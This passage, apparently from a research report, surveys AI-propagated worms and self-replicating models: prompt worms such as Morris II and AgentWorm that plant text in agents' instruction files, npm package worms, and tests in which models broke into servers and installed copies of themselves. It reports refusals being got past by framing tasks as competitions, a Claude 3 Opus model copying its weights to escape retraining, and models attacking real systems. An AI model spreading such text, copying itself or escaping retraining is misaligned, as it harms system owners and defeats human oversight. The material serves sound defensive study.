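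The part of the debate most relevant to worms is Boudry's argument about computer viruses, which he calls the closest analogue to feral AI. He argues that attackers and defenders have been in an arms race for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. That is true, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. As he and Friederich point out, most computer viruses replicate without variation and are at best marginal cases of natural selection. Programmers made nearly all the improvements, so this record of human attackers competing with human defenders offers little guidance on how people would cope with replicators that improved by themselves.

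*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a biologist's essay from 2022, takes a view almost opposite to Carlsmith's. It argues that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it. Fixed worms replicate but do not improve, so they meet only half of this condition. The condition also seems too strict, because a capable planner with control of important systems could be dangerous even as a single copy. Replication makes a system harder to remove, but Carlsmith's argument does not require it.

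Researchers have begun to work out how to measure and limit the risk of evolution. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to AI systems that help design their successors. It assumes that people will at first decide which systems receive computing power, and therefore which designs multiply. Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication and changing selection pressures so that deceptive systems do worse, according to their paper's abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. They want humans to have complete control over reproduction, for the reason shown in the calculation about resistant copies.

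Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot apply such controls until they can measure when a system can evolve. They propose adding an assessment of "evolvability" to existing checks on what a model can do. This would help identify replicators that might adapt to the defences used against them. It would not have flagged Slammer, whose copies were identical, so regulators would also need to know how fast a system can copy itself and whether anyone could stop it in time.

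## Fixed text and code that spread through AI agents and software packages, 2024 to 2026

A prompt worm is text that leads an AI system to pass the same text on to other AI systems. The text is as fixed as the code of Slammer, which database servers ran with no way to judge what it was. A language model can reason about the text it reads, so it may help the worm spread or refuse.

Unlike a prompt worm, a reasoning worm, such as the one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, uses a language model to work out its attacks. The best-studied prompt worms are laboratory experiments. The worms that spread widely on the Internet in 2025 and 2026 were ordinary programs that travelled in software packages.

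### How a prompt worm spreads

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. When an email assistant drafts a reply, the sequence may contain the user's request, the new message and several old emails for background. The model cannot reliably distinguish the user's text from the rest, so it may follow an instruction that a stranger wrote in an email. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

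A prompt worm is text that spreads from one AI assistant to another. An attacker sends a message containing the worm, and the recipient's assistant stores it. Later, the assistant retrieves the message while working on something else, treats the worm's text as an instruction, and includes a copy in its output. If that output goes to someone with a similar assistant, the process repeats.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, divide such a text into three parts: one that gets the model to obey, one that asks for a copy, and one that asks for some harmful action. If G is the model and w is the worm's text, the worm replicates when

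G(a + w + b) = c + w + p + d

Here a, b, c and d are harmless text, and p is the result of the harmful action, such as a list of private phone numbers. The output contains w, so it can infect the next assistant.

### Morris II

Cohen and colleagues named their worm Morris II. To avoid releasing it, they tested it on an email assistant they had built. They used 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose staff emails became public after it collapsed. They put the worm in every mailbox and ran the assistant 3,000 times on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. The assistant wrote a new email from a subject line in a third of the runs, expanded a draft in another third, and answered a message in the rest.

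A run counted as a full success if the assistant retrieved the worm, copied it exactly and leaked at least one private item. With 20 emails as background, the success rate was about 20 percent for replies and expanded drafts, and lower for new emails. An infected mailbox would therefore infect another after about five replies or expanded drafts. The worm would pass the epidemic threshold if the average user sent more than five of these to uninfected users of similar assistants before somebody removed it.

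Retrieval was the main obstacle to the worm's spread. When the assistant drew on 70 percent of a mailbox, it retrieved a worm that opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron 77 percent of the time, but one that opened with a greeting only 20 percent of the time, so an attacker gains a lot from knowing something about the target. Copying was more reliable once the assistant had retrieved the worm. In simulated chains of 20 employees, over 90 percent of attempts worked up to the eleventh step, and between 40 and 80 percent worked at the twentieth. A model that follows instructions accurately can be a better host for the worm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied it almost perfectly throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64 percent.

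Cohen and colleagues wrote a program called the Virtual Donkey to stop the worm. It compares the assistant's output with the emails the assistant has read and warns the user if they overlap too much. In the main test, it caught every worm and raised a false alarm about once in 66 emails. It was less accurate on emails from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State. Cohen and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt to it, and a worm that got the model to reword each copy might escape detection.

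Morris II would also be easy to notice, because the leaked data, and usually the worm's own text, would be visible in the email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the experiment showed such a worm was feasible, but was not evidence of one on public email systems. It adds that the term "zero-click" can mislead. The victim need not open an attachment or follow a link, but the assistant must still store, retrieve and process the message automatically.

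### Worms that persist in agents' files

An email assistant mostly writes text, but an AI agent can also run commands, edit files and send messages. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. It reads instruction files at the start of each session and can edit them itself, so anyone who gets it to add a line can influence all its later sessions.

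In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) present a worm they built to exploit this weakness. They called the worm ClawWorm when they first described it in March. An infected agent gets another agent in a shared chat to add the worm's text to its own instruction file. In later sessions, the newly infected agent carries out the payload and passes the worm to other agents it interacts with.

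The worm could enter an agent through a web page, an add-on from a public marketplace, or a direct message containing the text. For each route, Zhang and colleagues tried three payloads on five language models, with 50 trials of every combination, or 2,250 in all. The worm completed the whole cycle in 63 percent of trials, with rates from 40 percent on Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent on Minimax-M2.5. Add-ons worked best, at 82 percent, because even cautious models tended to accept them.

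Warnings in the instruction files helped only partly. The most specific warning, which told agents not to change their own files at the request of outsiders, cut the worm's success rate on four of the models from 65 to 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that infected agents often treated the warning and the worm as equally authoritative because both were in the same file. They then tested two of OpenClaw's built-in controls, which do not depend on the model's judgement. One restricts the commands an agent can run. The other is a sandbox that discards file changes when the session ends.

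| Stage the worm completed | No added control | Restricted commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the instruction file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Ran its payload | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed itself on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the payload but hardly affected the spread, because the agent could still edit files and send messages. Only the sandbox stopped the worm. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none had the sandbox turned on. Only 14 of these files came from active installations, though, so the sample is weak evidence about OpenClaw users in general.

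Zhang and colleagues also projected that the worm could infect about 95 percent of 40,000 agents, even if all of them ran on the most resistant model. This projection is much less certain than the trial results because it assumes that every infected agent meets five others in each round and that all agents are equally exposed. The trials took place on one computer, with no people in the chats and no other conversations to distract the agents. Zhang and colleagues accept that a real outbreak would be slower.

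In May 2026, Zha and Wang extended the idea to three agent frameworks in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*. They did not name the frameworks because the developers were still fixing the problem. They wrote a program that searched the frameworks' source code and found 31 places where outside text could be saved and later reach the model. Task lists that an agent checks on a schedule were especially useful to a worm because the agent would reread them without anyone restarting it or asking it to do anything.

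The worm spread from a single message to three agents in a row in each framework. It also infected a chain of three agents across different frameworks without being adapted to each one. There is less evidence for this worm than for AgentWorm because Zha and Wang withheld many details for safety and left most of the detailed measurements for a later version.

Their defence, RTW-A, is based on the order of events. To persist and spread, the worm needs untrusted text to enter a file, the model to read that file later, and the agent then to do something risky, such as sending a message:

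write → read → act

The defence labels every file that untrusted text may have influenced and stops the model from reading those files while the agent can still take risky actions. Agents often have to read outside messages to do their jobs, so after reading one, an agent needs approval for those actions. Zha and Wang proved that no worm can complete the sequence if the system checks every relevant read and action and never loses a label. In tests on one framework, the defence blocked all their attacks. The proof does not depend on the model recognizing an attack, but checking every relevant read and action is hard in software that can run arbitrary commands.

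### Shai-Hulud and other package worms

Programmers usually build programs partly from downloaded packages of reusable code, which often depend on other packages. The largest public collection of JavaScript packages is npm. A developer who maintains a package there can publish a new version with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. A worm that steals the token can publish infected versions of every package the developer controls.

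The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, in September 2025. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that it infected more than 500 packages. The worm searched each computer for login details, sent them to the attacker and posted them publicly. It then logged in to npm as the developer, added its code to other packages and published them. CISA advised developers to replace all their login details and go back to package versions released before 16 September.

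Like the Morris worm, Shai-Hulud found its next targets in information on the machine it had already infected. It spreads only when a package is installed, so it is not strictly a worm, but developers install packages routinely and many systems do so automatically. NCSC's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), an alert from New Zealand's cybersecurity centre, reports that a new version affected almost 500 packages that November.

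A larger outbreak, ChainDrop, began on 4 August 2026. According to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026), attackers took over the GitHub account of a developer behind keyv, a package with about 127 million weekly downloads. They published infected versions through the project's normal release process, so the versions carried valid signatures. NotPetya's use of stolen logins had exposed a similar problem, since identity checks do not stop an attacker who has someone else's credentials.

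Counts of infected packages vary. Microsoft reported more than 400, and the security company StepSecurity listed 444 while the number was still rising. Another company, Aikido, found at least 868, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*. SecurityWeek cites a StepSecurity count of 2,212 infected versions in under four hours. This count is higher because the worm republished many old versions of each package. The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's headline are the packages' normal traffic, which indicates how far the worm could have reached but not how many computers it infected.

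AI tools played a minor role in these outbreaks. ChainDrop could use stolen GitHub credentials to add configuration files for Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code to a project, which gave it another way to reach the project's other developers. But it spread mainly through stolen publishing tokens, and it used the editor in the same way as the AI tool. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) describes an earlier package worm, from February 2026, that tampered with AI tools on victims' computers and used package names resembling those of real packages, including Claude Code. An experiment called AgentHopper relied on AI much more. It spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of such attacks.

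People planned Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, notes that the attacker has nothing more to do once the worm has its first account. People also wrote the new versions, as with Mirai, and old versions could still work. In September 2026, Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reported that Aikido had found a Shai-Hulud payload in four new package releases, 111 days after its last appearance. Researchers had already documented that payload, but it still got past npm's malware scanning.

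Package worms have spread outside the laboratory, but incident reports mostly give the number of affected packages, which is a poor guide to losses. There is no good evidence that any of these worms did damage on the scale of NotPetya. Stolen credentials can lead to thefts months later, so some losses may be hard to trace. There is also no good evidence that prompt worms have caused major damage outside experiments.

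### Copied personas

Behaviour may also spread between AI systems without a worm. Adele Lopez described a possible case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez collected public posts by people whose chatbots, often OpenAI's GPT-4o, had taken on a mystical persona and talked about having awakened. Some users posted texts, known as seeds, that other people could paste into their own chatbots to bring out a similar persona.

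These personas could be replicators, but they are not worms, because a person decides to make each copy. A persona that moves its users to post seeds will tend to become more common, whether or not the chatbot aims to spread. But the posts are better evidence that people shared seeds than that the seeds worked. Similar personas could also have arisen independently, since many people were talking to the same model.

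### What the host's reasoning adds

The text of a prompt worm does not plan, but the AI agent it infects may. An agent that accepts AgentWorm's request plans on a small scale to carry out an instruction that somebody else wrote, since it has to find the right file, edit it correctly and later explain the change to another agent.

This gives fixed text some of the flexibility that machine code lacks. The 1988 worm needed a separate version for each type of computer, whereas AgentWorm's text worked at least some of the time on all five models. Infected agents could also send follow-up messages when a target did not comply at once, and make up to three attempts. The extra attempts raised the success rate on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54 to 78 percent. Zhang and colleagues point out that repeating a request can raise the success rate by itself, because a model's answers vary, so the increase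 is not clear evidence of clever persuasion.

Infected agents did not adapt the worm to new defences. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped it in every trial. When Zhang and colleagues moved the worm to another framework, Hermes Agent, a security scanner blocked the original payloads every time. The researchers then rewrote the worm to evade the scanner, much as people had adapted Conficker, and the new version succeeded in 57 percent of trials. A more capable host might have found its own way past the scanner if the worm's text had included an instruction to do so, but such a worm would be close to a reasoning worm.

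Reasoning also allows a host to refuse. Kimi-K2.5 often declined to change its instruction file, and sometimes accepted the change but later refused to run the payload. An unpatched copy of SQL Server had no way to refuse Slammer. The reasoning that lets a model carry out a vague instruction can therefore also protect it, although in these trials it was far from reliable protection.

Prompt worms may also evolve more easily than ordinary worms. Most random changes to machine code break it, but a reworded instruction often still works, and the next host receives the new wording. In the AgentWorm trials, though, rewording mostly harmed the worm. When agents passed it on as a direct message, an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a peer. These chains reached an average of 3 agents, compared with 4.8 when the worm travelled in an add-on, which agents did not have to rewrite.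 Natural selection could still favour a rare change that helped the worm, but the chains lasted at most five steps, far too few to test this.

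## AI models that copy themselves, 2023 to 2026

AgentWorm spread by copying only its text from one agent to another, not the language models that read it. Since 2023 researchers have also studied autonomous replication, in which an AI model obtains other computers and runs copies of itself on them without human control.

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and ordinary software that runs it. A model that can access its own weights can copy them like any other file. By October 2026, models had installed working copies on other machines in several laboratory tests, and in some of these tests they first had to break into the machines.

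### Threat models and steps

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues introduced a threat model (a description of how some kind of harm could come about) called "autonomous replication and adaptation". *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) explains it as a model deploying and spreading itself without human control. In 2024 METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown.

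*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways replication could start. A person could release a model with instructions to spread, much as people released the older worms, or a model could start copying itself on its own initiative. The second route requires a model that is inclined to replicate as well as able to. In most experiments, researchers tell the model to spread, so the results are good evidence about the first route but only partial evidence about the second.

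There is some evidence that models try to copy themselves in particular circumstances. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out of its developer's control in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations.

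Whoever starts it, replication takes several steps. The history of worms suggests that fixed instructions can manage part of each one.

| Step | What fixed instructions can do | Where planning seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Get computers | Enter machines that share a known flaw, as WannaCry did | Enter a machine whose weakness nobody specified in advance |
| Copy the weights | Send a file to a machine the program already controls | Take the weights of a model that a company guards |
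| Start running | Start the model on machines that are all set up alike | Install it on unfamiliar hardware and fix whatever goes wrong |
| Avoid shutdown | Persist on machines that people neglect, as Conficker did | Respond to people who are hunting for the copies |
| Pay for it | Use stolen computers, at no cost | Earn money and rent computers |

Starting the model may be harder than it sounds. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, argues that this is the step where ordinary automated programs fail. An installation that works on one machine often fails on the next because of a different driver, too little memory or conflicting software. A worm such as WannaCry avoided most of this trouble because it was a small program for one operating system.

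### RepliBench and the Fudan tests

The first systematic tests measured the steps of self-replication separately. RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing copies on other computers and keeping those copies running for a long time. Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the steps and were improving rapidly.

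Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, by a measure that gives a model ten attempts and counts one success as enough. This is a generous standard. If a single attempt works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which reaches 50 percent when *p* is only about 7 percent. A replicator also has to complete the steps one after another. Four steps that each worked half the time would all succeed in only one run out of 16, although a program that could repeat a failed step would do better.

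Researchers at Fudan University in China tested whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could copy themselves in full, rather than testing the separate skills involved. In their first study, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a running copy of itself on a separate file system in 50 percent of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90 percent. According to the essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, these models were weaker than the best of the time, and the study had some statistical gaps. In a second study in 2025, the smaller Qwen2.5 32B succeeded in 70 percent of trials.

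The models in the Fudan tests already had access to the copy's destination, so they did not have to obtain a computer. A short script could also copy and start a model on a machine prepared for it. The results matter mainly because the models worked out the necessary commands themselves.

### Palisade's test of breaking in

In May 2026 the research group Palisade, where Air and colleagues work, combined the steps. The group told each model to break into a server, take the login details stored there and install a working copy of a model. The servers were deliberately weak. Each ran a web application with one easily exploited flaw of a common type and had none of the firewalls or detection systems a company would normally use. The instructions gave the server's address but did not identify the flaw.

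A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The headline success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which changes some rates a great deal.

| Model | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
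| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The rates are rough because the samples are small. For Qwen3.6-27B, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 47 percent. But the improvement between versions of Claude is much too large to be due to chance.

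Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of its attempts, but it copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had supplied, rather than its own. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on its own systems, so this was not self-replication in the strict sense. The new copy is a Qwen model, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19 percent of its own attempts, so the success rate of the first generation is a poor guide to how the second would do. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself, so its 33 percent success rate is a better guide to how a real chain might go.

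Installing the copy was harder than breaking into the server. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, but it produced only six working copies. This fits the Chinese article's claim about setup, although the servers had been made very easy to enter, so the comparison understates how hard breaking in is.

Refusals were not reliable protection. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 percent of the runs against the first server, none of the 114 against the second, and 78 percent against the third. When it refused, it often called the task unauthorized access. Presenting the task as a security competition or a safety evaluation could get past the refusals, and people can remove safety training from an open-weight model by training it further.

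Palisade also tested whether a copy could go on to make another. In one version, researchers saved each successful copy and used it as the starting point for many new runs. The success rate was 19 percent for the first step, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. If every copy had just one attempt, three successes in a row would therefore happen about once in a thousand tries:

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

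However, a worm can make more than one attempt. At a success rate of 33 percent, it would pass the epidemic threshold if each copy averaged just over three attempts on separate vulnerable machines before somebody removed it.

In a more realistic version, Air and colleagues rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second machine, installed itself and passed on the instruction, and its copies did the same on the third and fourth. Each machine had a different flaw, and nobody intervened. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. This is one successful demonstration, so we cannot infer from it how often such a chain would work.

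The models showed some planning. In most successful runs, they copied the weights from the machine they were on. In a few, they found the same weights on a public website and downloaded them from there, though nobody had suggested it. A worm with fixed propagation logic could use a second source only if its programmer had listed one. However, the models were planning how to complete a task that the researchers had chosen.

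Finding targets would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, according to Air and colleagues. A target server has to be reachable, vulnerable and equipped with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Only a small share of Internet servers have suitable GPUs.

### The Toronto worm

A month later, a team led from the University of Toronto described a reasoning worm that had to work out its own route through a network, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The worm ran an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. They had given each machine a common vulnerability.

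On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4. Its longest chain was seven generations. The paper's figure for the share of the network exploited, 73.8 percent, matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified. As a share of all 33 machines, 23.1 is 70 percent. The reported replication rate, 61.8 percent, is based on all 33.

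The worm installed its language model only on machines with a suitable GPU. Copies on weaker devices sent prompts to one of these machines and received instructions in return. The worm therefore had a much wider range of targets than Palisade's models, but many of its copies depended on a few GPU machines. Defenders who disconnected one of those machines would presumably disable every copy that relied on it, at least until those copies connected to another.

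Unlike a fixed worm, the Toronto worm examined each machine, chose an attack and tried something else if the attack failed. It also read published advisories while it ran and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after its model's training data ended. A worm that could turn new advisories into attacks within days would leave people little time to install patches.

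This counts as agentic planning on a small scale by Carlsmith's definition, because the worm used information about a machine to choose actions likely to give it control. It is also the first worm to decide after release which method to try against which computer, a decision Morris made before releasing his.

But the experiment's conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had a flaw, and even so the worm failed to install itself on more than 12 of the 33 in a typical week. For safety, the researchers gave it no tools for hiding and did not ask it to hide, so nobody knows how well it would have done against people trying to remove it.

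### Anthropic's test on household devices

Both of those experiments needed at least one powerful GPU. On 12 October 2026 Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, published tests of whether models could replicate without data-centre hardware. They suggested that small models might be only months from copying themselves across smart ovens, television boxes and similar devices.

The researchers tested parts of the process separately. In the first test, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In the second, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory and cost about $55, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Together the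 boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 400-token reply would take about 17 minutes.

The third test most closely resembled the spread of a worm. The researchers connected eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, placed a worm on one of them, and instructed it to find the others and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

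The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out two limits that Zhou and Freeman state themselves. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the worm did not have to break in, and the results are an upper limit on what would happen in practice. The model that directed the copying also ran on a separate server, because the devices were too small for it, and the model that spread was a smaller one with 8 billion parameters. In Palisade's test, Claude Opus 4.6 likewise planned the copying of a different model.

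Zhou and Freeman expect an outbreak of this kind to take days to double in size, compared with 75 minutes for Mirai, which infected similar devices. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become a million in about two months. Zhou and Freeman worry more about removal than speed, because the copies would have no central server to switch off.

Slow growth should make cleanup easier, however. A doubling time of three days means a copy takes just over four days on average to produce another. Mozi's infections of routers and video recorders last two days on average. If copies of a small AI model disappeared as quickly, because people restarted or replaced their devices, most copies would be gone before they reproduced, and the model would stop spreading and die out. To survive, copies would have to last longer, for example by staying on a device through a restart.

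Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman forecast that if such models keep improving at their past rate, one will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and small replicators "may be possible soon after", though they call the date a rough estimate. Such a model would still need a computer with enough memory to run it. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried to run small models on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. A model with 1 billion parameters fitted, but it tried to turn on a garage light that was not on its list of devices. A model with 4 billion parameters was too large to run alongside the computer's normal work.

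Splitting a model among many devices gets around this limit, but the model runs slowly. The Chinese article describes a calculation based on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. But Anthropic's 15 boxes shared one local network, whereas most homes have only one or two such devices. A copy spread over 15 homes would have to send its intermediate results across the Internet, so it would probably run even more slowly than 0.39 tokens per second.

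### The sceptics' case

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic had set up its experiment to succeed. He pointed out that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines let anyone in. In his view, the tests showed no hacking, no agency and no self-replication. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, considered the study a useful reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

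Kurtzer is right that Anthropic's worm did not hack anything and that the model that did the planning did not copy itself. His objections are weaker against the evidence as a whole, because Palisade's and Toronto's models did break into computers, and Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights. The point about instructions matters only for whether a model would start on its own. WannaCry was also programmed to spread, and that did not make it less harmful.

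A more serious weakness of all three experiments is that their targets were easy. Real companies use several layers of protection, and their web applications rarely store the login details for the whole server. Still, there is some evidence that current models can get into real systems. In July 2026 a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner left a test environment connected to the Internet. Anthropic had told its models that the environment was simulated, and they attacked real systems as if these were part of the exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That incident involved no copying, but the same mistake in a replication test would have released the worm.

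In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, some security experts doubt that models can spread unnoticed, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too much computing power, and that human attackers who use AI are a more immediate worry.

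Size is a real barrier to copying the strongest models. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. Some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, which at the same rate would take up more than 5,000 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying 119 gigabytes takes 16 minutes, but copying 5,000 takes 11 hours, and the receiving machine would then need enough chips to run the model. Size is a much lower barrier for Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single GPU in Palisade's tests and which its owners had already made public.

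Air and colleagues note that companies working with AI routinely move big model files and start new model servers, so large transfers are less conspicuous there. Each copy in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while a 2024 industry report put the median time for a company to detect an intrusion at ten days. A company that had installed a system to monitor for such transfers could detect them much faster than that median.

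### Whether copies would evolve

An AI model that copies its weights makes an exact duplicate. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Hintze argues that such a model therefore cannot evolve, just as the Slammer worm could not.

Hintze tested other ways a language model could reproduce. In one, a very small model wrote out a program that trained a new model to write the same program. Mistakes in the writing acted as mutations. Three generations each produced 20 offspring, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The rest all had fatal mutations, as Iliopoulos and colleagues would predict. When Hintze added a long stretch of comments to the program, which the computer ignored, a harmless mutation appeared in the comments, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

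In further experiments, selection improved these tiny replicators, so language models can evolve in principle. But the models had at most about 1.2 million parameters and did nothing except replicate. A large model would have to teach its offspring everything it had learned. Even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this took days of GPU time and passed on only part of the knowledge. Hintze considers such reproduction technically and economically infeasible for now. Selection also tends to lower mutation rates, and a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its rate to zero by copying itself exactly.

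However, a reasoning worm can adapt without evolving. When small models in Anthropic's experiments left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The weights stayed the same, but each copy inherited what earlier copies had written. These notes weaken Hintze's conclusion about exact copies. If copies wrote different notes, and better notes led to more copies, the notes could meet the conditions for natural selection even though the weights did not. Nobody has tested this over many generations.

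A worm that passed on useful notes could keep changing after it lost contact with its author, which Conficker could not do. So far, the notes have only made an assigned task easier, and no published experiment has tested such a worm against defenders who change their methods in response.

### Fixed and reasoning worms compared

The experiments suggest that reasoning gives a worm more targets at the cost of speed.

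| | Fixed worm | Reasoning worm |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a copy to infect another machine | 12 seconds for Slammer, 33 minutes for Code Red | 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, with the target supplied |
| Range of targets | Machines with flaws its programmers chose | Machines with many kinds of flaws, but some need enough computing power to run the model |
| Response to patching | Cannot enter a patched machine by that flaw | Can look for another flaw |
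| Size | 376 bytes for Slammer, 3.7 megabytes for WannaCry | About 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B, less for smaller models |
| Visibility | Depends mainly on how much it scans | Scanning, large transfers and heavy use of GPUs |

The difference in speed is greater than the table suggests, because Palisade's models did not have to search for victims and often failed. If suitable servers were easy to find and each copy succeeded in one of every three hour-long attempts, the number of copies would grow by a third each hour and double about every two and a half hours. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. In the Toronto experiment, the number of copies grew from one to about 21 in seven days, an average of one doubling every 38 hours. Growth probably started faster and slowed as the remaining machines became harder to enter.

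Automated systems and even people could respond to an outbreak at that pace. The worm's advantage is that a simple response might not work. Suppose that there are 20 kinds of flaw and that each occurs independently on 5 percent of machines. A fixed worm that exploits one of them can enter 5 percent of machines, and none once everybody has installed the patch. A worm that can exploit all 20 can enter

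1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

of machines. If everybody patches one flaw, 19 remain, and it can still enter

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62 percent

Real flaws tend to occur together on neglected machines, so the true share would be lower. But the example shows why a single patch, which would have ended WannaCry, would hardly slow a worm of this kind.

Patching is still useful, because a machine without any flaw that the worm can find stays safe, however well the worm reasons. General measures also work against many attacks at once. Separating the parts of Maersk's network, for example, would have limited a reasoning worm too. The Toronto researchers recommend isolating networks in this way, and suggest adapting the worm's abilities to find and patch vulnerabilities before an attacker exploits them.

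A reasoning worm also has to hide much more data than Slammer, which fit in a single packet. Sending Qwen3.5-122B over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than two and a half hours. The Toronto design reduces this problem because most of its copies do not carry the model, but those copies have to keep contacting the machines that do, and defenders could look for that traffic.

### Replication in company safety frameworks

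AI companies publish frameworks in which they specify which abilities require extra safeguards before they release a model or develop it further. Air and colleagues trace how two of the largest companies reduced the role of autonomous replication in these documents while models were getting better at replicating.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger ASL-3, a stricter level of security and safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it a "checkpoint", a sign that did not by itself require ASL-3. Version 3.0, from 2026, removed it from the list of ASL-3 thresholds. Similarly, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, moved replication from the abilities the company tracks to a research category. As a result, neither policy now delays a model's release because the model can replicate.

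Neither change means that the companies stopped studying the subject, and Anthropic ran experiments on it in October 2026. A reasonable argument for the change is that the ability to copy a model onto a weak server does little harm by itself, so a framework might do better to focus on hacking skills, which determine how many servers a model could reach.

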